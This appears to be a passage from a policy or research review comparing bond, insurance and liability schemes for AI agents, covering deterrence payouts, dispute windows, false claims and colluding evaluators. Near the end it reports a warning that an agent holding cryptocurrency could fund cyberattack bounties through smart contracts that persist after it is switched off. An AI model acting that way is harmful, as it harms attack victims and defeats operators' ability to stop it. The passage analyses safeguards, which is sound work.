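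The labels for the other two benchmarks are also uncertain. Each run was labeled as containing a violation or not by a majority vote of three language models. These labels matched those of human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs, but in the ClawsBench sample they identified only one of the five violations that the reviewers found.

Under the deterrence condition, these rates determine the minimum payout. If a customer-service provider gains 4 from a violation, the payout must exceed 25 with the original records (4 divided by the difference between 17.9% and 1.9%) and about 7 with the fuller ones. This assumes that users file a claim whenever the rule would support one. If they miss half of the violations, the payout must be roughly twice as large.

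The insurance gives a provider a financial reason to run the same rules before each call and block the calls that break them, since this could avoid many payouts. None of the three proposals has been tried on providers with their own money at risk, so it is unknown whether providers would do this.

### A bond that also limits liability

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people an agent affects decide each period whether it may run. Supporters and objectors each contribute a special currency. For each side, the mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total. Five supporters who give 4 each have a combined weight of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 has a weight of 36.

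If support exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent receives a limited budget of computing power, which the chips enforce. Outside safety evaluators set an upper limit that no vote can raise.

The firm deploying the agent first posts a bond, which it forfeits if an audit or a court-like process finds that an authorised run caused harm. In return, the firm owes at most the bond for conduct within the authorised limits, but its liability for anything outside them has no cap. Chandra and colleagues see the cap as the firm's reason to join the scheme.

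The cap can also let a firm pay much less than the harm it causes. Suppose a run is worth 10 to the firm and has a 10% chance of causing damage of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, but with a bond of 50 the firm expects to forfeit only 5, so it goes ahead. It would expect to forfeit the same amount if the damage were a million. The cap would limit even a rich firm's losses, much as a lack of assets limits what a judgment-proof firm can lose.

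Chandra and colleagues restrict the mechanism to agents whose effects people can reverse, and leave catastrophic risks to the safety limit. They also say it doesn't suit diffuse, delayed or contested harm, because no verifier could credibly settle claims about it. That rules out much of the harm that arrives after an agent's planning horizon. They prove theorems about how people would vote, but nobody has built or tested the mechanism.

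Bonded Recourse excludes unlimited harm from the bond's coverage. Somebody therefore has to classify each action correctly beforehand, but an action that looks repairable may turn out to have leaked data. The contract's exclusion then applies, and the victim receives nothing from the bond.

As another safeguard, Baxi (2026) suggests in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* limiting the total penalties in an agent's open contracts based on its robustness test results. An agent that tests badly could take on only contracts with small total penalties. But the limit covers only the written penalties, so a contract whose possible damage far exceeds its penalty could still pass.

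### How long to hold the bond

A dispute window is the period in which someone can claim against the money before the operator gets it back. Verifiable Agent Insurance allows 30 days after a session, and Bonded Recourse lets each contract set its own deadlines.

Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing damage of 100. Half of such harms surface within 7 days and 90% within 90 days, and the operator forfeits the whole bond if harm surfaces before the bond is released. The table compares two release dates that give the same average charge, assuming the operator could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money.

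| Release date | Chance of forfeiting | Bond for an average charge of 9 | Cost of locking up the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 5% | 180 | 0.35 |
| Day 90 | 9% | 100 | 2.47 |

The bond released on day 7 has to be 1.8 times as large, but it costs the operator only about a seventh as much because it ties up the money for much less time. If operators couldn't influence when harm surfaces, the short window would be better value, at least as a deterrent.

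However, with the short window, there is no charge for the half of harms that surface after day 7. If an operator can choose between a method whose damage shows within days and one whose damage takes a month to show, the bond makes the second method look free. As operators switch to the second method, the share of harms that surface in the first week falls. If that share drops to 10%, the bond has to rise to 900 to keep the average charge at 9.

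A bond that shrinks in steps is a compromise. Holding 129 for the first week and half of that until day 90 also gives an average charge of 9, costs 1.71 in lost earnings, and still charges something for harms that appear after the first week.

A bond held until day 90, like any refundable deposit, deters only an operator that plans that far ahead. A surety can make it deter operators with shorter horizons too, by charging riskier operators more today.

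### Who receives the forfeited money

If the damage is 100 and the victim receives the whole bond of 180, the victim gains 80 from being harmed. The simplest way to prevent this is to destroy the forfeited money, which blockchain developers call burning.

The question of what should happen to a forfeited bond came up during work on *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for jobs in which one evaluator decides whether escrow goes to the agent's provider. According to Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026), the proposals for adding a bond to this standard would burn whatever a provider forfeits. Moonbeam argues for paying the victim instead, up to the damage an adjudicator finds. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome because it plans to sell guarantees for agents' work, and it had not deployed its own contracts when it published this view.

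A provider loses the same amount whether the money is burned or paid to the claimant, so the choice affects deterrence mainly through the number of claims. Burning removes the payout for true and false claims alike, so a victim who has to spend time and risk a deposit may not file one. Burning therefore lowers both p and q in the deterrence condition. Moonbeam cites a report of only 12 requests for a resolution among 96,475 registered agents as evidence that people skip checks that bring them no benefit. This evidence is weak because many of those agents may never have done any work.

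Paying victims encourages both true and false claims. A deposit that claimants lose if their claim fails can stop people from filing at random. If the payout is 100 and a baseless claim succeeds 6.7% of the time (the overall false-alarm rate in Hua and colleagues' tests), a deposit above about 7.2 makes such claims unprofitable.

A dishonest user who knows the rules could make a request that triggers a false alarm, then claim the payout. In 15 of the 22 false alarms with the fuller records, the cause was information that appeared only in ordinary language. In one task, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the rule flagged the email because the address wasn't on the approved list.

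Hua and colleagues accept that users may provoke violations, because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever a user tells it. But their contract pays a fixed sum regardless of the loss, so provoking a violation can be profitable. A provider can also provoke violations in its own sessions to move the reserve back to its own wallet before real victims claim. Burning the money instead of paying it out would remove the profit in both cases. Moonbeam's cap would remove most of it, but someone would then have to measure the damage, which the fixed payout avoids.

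A designer could split the bond between the victim and a fund for people whose harm surfaces after day 7. With the bond of 180, the victim would receive 100 for the damage and the other 80 could go to the fund. The fund would collect an average of 4 per action against late harm of 5, so it could cover four-fifths of that harm. It would cover a smaller share if operators switched to slower kinds of damage.

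*Resourced Authority* describes its bond as burned, but the money goes to people who suffered verified harm and had contributed to the opposing side. A supporter who is harmed gets nothing. Since the share depends on the harm and not on the size of the contribution, anyone who is worried could qualify by making a token contribution to the opposing side.

### Wrong verdicts

Bonded Recourse relies on outsiders to catch inflated claims. A challenger puts up a deposit, wins the claimant's deposit if the claim is false and loses its own if the claim is valid. Let γ be the challenger's deposit divided by the claimant's, and k the cost of checking divided by the claimant's deposit. A challenge is worthwhile if the chance that the claim is false exceeds

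(γ + k) / (1 + γ).

With equal deposits of 100 and a checking cost of 20, the challenger has to be more than 60% sure. Halving the challenger's deposit lowers the threshold to 47%, but makes it cheaper to obstruct honest victims.

Few people will check small claims, since checking can cost more than they could win. In simulations by Bindschaedler and colleagues, losses rose about fivefold when claimants inflated their claims and nobody challenged them. When challengers colluded, they defeated 58% of valid claims. Both scenarios were deliberate worst cases, so the figures don't predict how often either would happen.

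An arbitrator may also be the provider under another name. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion points out that a contract can check that the evaluator and the provider use different addresses, but not that they are different people. According to another post in the thread, the job then closes normally, the provider collects the fee, and the client receives nothing. Drawing evaluators at random from a pool would make this harder, though a provider could still fill the pool with its own accounts.

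### The cost of entry for small operators

Bonded Recourse's five sample contracts require bonds of $5,000 to $50,000, each ten times the contract's largest payout. An operator that wanted all five would have to lock up $87,500. The multiple of ten is meant to cover failures that happen together. In a simulation, it fully covered eight at once but not sixteen.

Verifiable Agent Insurance is much easier for small providers to join, because a provider's reserve needs to cover only one payout. If one fault affects twenty users, the first claimant gets paid and the other nineteen wait for the provider to add money, which it may never do. Small reserves therefore shift risk to users, much as undersized well bonds shifted it to the public.

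On Base, Hua and colleagues paid about half a cent to file a claim and another 0.2 cents for the verdict. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that settling an undisputed claim there would cost $278, more than a quarter of the $1,000 maximum payout, but they assume a price for computation thousands of times higher than Hua and colleagues paid. Fees are therefore a smaller obstacle than the $278 estimate suggests.

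### Giving agents money they control

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, warn that blockchain payments can make an agent's mistakes and crimes harder to stop. No bank can reverse a transfer, nobody can easily trace an account to its owner, and even the person who wrote a smart contract usually can't change it after releasing it. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip somebody a small sum but sent tokens worth about $450,000.

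Smart contracts can also help an agent recruit accomplices. The kind of contract that compensates a victim once evidence proves that a stated event happened can be used to pay a bounty for a cyberattack. The accomplice doesn't need to trust the agent or know that it is an AI, and the offer stands even after somebody switches the agent off.

These risks apply less to the main proposals, because the operator or provider posts the money and the agent needs no wallet. They apply fully to AgentBond, an extension its developer announced in the *ERC-8183* thread, because it requires agents to post bonds from their own wallets. An agent with enough money for a large bond also has enough to rent computers or hire people.

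Marino and Juels recommend research on spending limits, transfers that need a human signature, and switches that disable a harmful contract. They concede that blockchains are easier to stop in practice than in principle. For example, the issuers of some digital dollars can freeze them. Bonded Recourse holds its bonds in one of these currencies, USDC, so the issuer could freeze the bonds in its vault.

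A switch that disables a bond contract would protect users from errors in the contract's code. But whoever controls the switch could also block a valid payout, which Bonded Recourse uses a blockchain to prevent. Requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the switch would reduce that risk, but victims would still have to trust those parties.
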